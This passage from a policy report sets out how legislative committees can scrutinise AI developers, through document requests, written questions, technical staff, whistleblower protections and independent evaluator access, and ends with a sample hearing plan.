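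Congressional committees can add such questions to their own rules without waiting for legislation. The burden falls mainly on small organizations, which have fewer staff to fill in forms and may have donors who want privacy. The privacy concern is reasonable, since Transformer reported in 2025 that OpenAI had subpoenaed more nonprofits than was previously known. Asking only about large donors, and for ranges rather than exact sums, would reduce the burden. Members also shouldn't assume that an interest stops influencing a witness once it has been declared.

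### Documents before the session and written questions afterwards

If members request documents early, they can test a witness's claims during the hearing. Waxman's subcommittee could do this in 1994 because it already had Philip Morris's manuscript on nicotine. For an AI model, members should first request the list of safety tests, including any that the developer planned but abandoned.

The main burden of requesting a company's records is staff time. A company that receives a vague request can send 50,000 pages the day before the hearing, and a committee with two overworked researchers will learn little from them. Short requests that name specific records work better. The committee also has to store sensitive material securely, since a leak could help an attacker.

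When a witness promises to check an answer, legislators can follow up with written questions, which members of Congress call questions for the record. These are useful for getting an exact figure or date, and they make it harder for a company to blame a missing answer on the choice of witness.

A committee could put pressure on a developer without a subpoena by sending the kind of letter Onwurah sent to the AI minister. She asked four questions about the Hugging Face breach and four about Clifford, gave him two weeks to reply, and said she intended to publish both her letter and the minister's response.

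But lawyers usually write such replies, which arrive after the press has moved on to other stories. Committees should therefore publish a list of the questions a company did not answer, much as Greg Casar did after OpenAI's first reply to him.

### Technical staff for legislators

Specialist staff can read a test report before the hearing and tell members what is missing from it. The Office of Technology Assessment, which Congress closed in 1995, had about 140 permanent staff and cost a little over $20 million a year. A board split equally between the two parties oversaw it.

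Its work on missile defence shows how this can help when a source has secret knowledge and a stake in the outcome. In 1984 the physicist Ashton Carter concluded in a paper for the office that a near-perfect space-based defence was too remote a prospect to guide national policy. The Pentagon, which wanted to build the defence, asked the office to withdraw the paper. The office had outside experts review it and kept it in print. But findings like this one also made enemies for the office in Congress.

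The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, has taken over some of this work, and it set up a larger science and technology team in 2019. Its right to see records mainly covers federal agencies and recipients of federal money. When it studied generative AI in 2024, commercial developers gave it only general information about their training data. The GAO can help members understand a subject, but they may still need a subpoena to get a developer's records.

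Britain's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) is much smaller. It interviews researchers, companies and others to write short briefings, which outside experts review. The briefings help MPs prepare, but POST doesn't investigate individual companies.

Congress may get another chance to build its expertise, because Democrats won both chambers in November 2026. In October, Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become Speaker of the House, did not rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee leaders then lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). One AI bill in 2026 could have gone to as many as eight House committees. A single committee could more easily hire a few people who understand model testing and keep them on the subject.

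### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can tell a committee which documents to ask for, but they are less likely to do so if they could lose their jobs for it. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, a U.S. Senate bill, would forbid companies from retaliating. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with two other Republicans and three Democrats.

The federal AI whistleblower bill would cover current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe is a security weakness or a violation. A violation could include a company failing to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley tried to speed the bill through the Senate by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending on 5 November. It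 will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that 22 groups signed a letter supporting the bill, and that Grassley's main complaint is about the severance and confidentiality agreements AI companies allegedly use to discourage disclosures.

California already has a narrower law, SB 53, in force since January 2026. It protects staff who work on the most serious safety risks when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The law does not cover outside evaluators, so it might not help someone in Balesni's position even if his account of his dismissal is right.

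His case shows why the details matter. Casar said "Looks like they're firing whistleblowers", according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, while OpenAI said its investigation had confirmed mishandling of sensitive information. A clear law would let a court or agency examine the evidence and decide between the two accounts.

Whistleblower laws have drawbacks. An employee might reveal a weakness that hasn't been fixed, or claim protection after being fired for reasons unrelated to safety. A secure channel to a few trained committee staff would reduce the first problem. Grassley's bill also doesn't clearly cover someone who thinks the company is reckless in general but can't point to a specific danger or broken law.

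### Guaranteed access for independent evaluators

A legal right of access to a developer's models would let evaluators criticize the developer without worrying that it won't invite them back. To work well, the law would have to specify what evaluators can see, how long they have and what they may publish, and prevent developers from choosing a lenient evaluator.

The United States has no such federal right. *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) reports that in June 2026 President Trump asked developers to submit advanced models voluntarily for government review up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The same month, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published a draft bill that would require the largest developers to undergo outside audits twice a year. Companies that broke the rules could face penalties of up to $1 million a day.

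The draft was later split, and its safety provisions went into the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July. The act would require frontier developers to report safety incidents and accept review by "independent verification organizations". In mid-September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and a December vote on a combined package, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). There is no clear public sign that the House had voted on it by early December, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress passes it.

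The next Congress may well return to the idea. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat whom Saxena quoted, said outside audits already appeal to both large developers and safety advocates. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) finds support in both parties for compulsory rules on frontier models but says divided government makes their scope and timing uncertain. In Britain, compulsory access is still a committee recommendation.

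Giving evaluators access to an unreleased model would increase the number of people who could steal or leak it, and testing could delay a useful product. If developers pay the evaluators and can replace them, the evaluators will have much the same reason to soften their criticism as they do now. Funding the evaluations through a public fee on developers, and having a regulator assign the evaluators, would weaken that incentive.

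### An illustrative witness plan

The following plan is for a hypothetical hearing. A developer has trained a model and wants to release it in two months. The committee wants to know how dangerous the model is and whether the planned safeguards are good enough.

1. Four weeks before the hearing, the committee asks the developer for its full list of safety tests, its log of incidents involving the model and its threshold for release, including any changes to the threshold. It asks the government institute and an outside evaluator what access they requested and what they received.
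2. Two weeks before, the documents are due. If the list of tests is missing, the chair seeks a subpoena.
3. One week before, technical staff interview two of the developer's employees separately and write members a short note on the gaps. All witnesses declare their interests.

The public session then lasts three hours.

| Panel | Witnesses | Minutes | Task | Documents for members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
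| 1 | The developer's head of testing and the engineer who handled its latest incident, under oath | 45 | Say what staff tested, found and reported | List of tests, results, incident log |
| 2 | A government tester and an outside evaluator | 40 | Say which results they could reproduce and what they couldn't see | Their results and access agreements |
| 3 | A former employee and an academic who studies testing | 30 | Describe pressure on staff and what the tests miss | Declared interests, internal messages about the release |
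| 4 | A hospital's head of computer security and someone harmed by an earlier model | 20 | Describe the cost of a failure and whether complaints get results | Incident reports, the complaint and the company's reply |
| 5 | The developer's chief executive, under oath | 30 | Answer the earlier panels and make commitments with dates | Release threshold, records of the release decision |
| 6 | One witness from each earlier panel | 15 | Correct each other | A staff list of disputed facts |

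The developer supplies three of the nine witnesses and gets 75 minutes, plus its share of the last panel. Its technical staff go first because nobody can usefully criticize the tests until members know which ones took place. The chief executive speaks later so that the discussion doesn't start from the company's views on policy. In London the critics went first, which works well when they already have specific complaints.

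In the U.S. House, committee staff could question the first panel. A Commons committee would need to ask for the two employees by name or job title.

Members hear about unrepaired weaknesses in a closed session afterwards, and the committee keeps a transcript. The committee sends written questions within three working days and publishes the answers ten working days later.

The plan leaves out rivals and campaign groups, who can send written evidence. A hearing on a licensing law would need them more and the engineers less. The four-week timetable is too slow if the company plans to release the model within days, but the committee should still insist on the list of tests.
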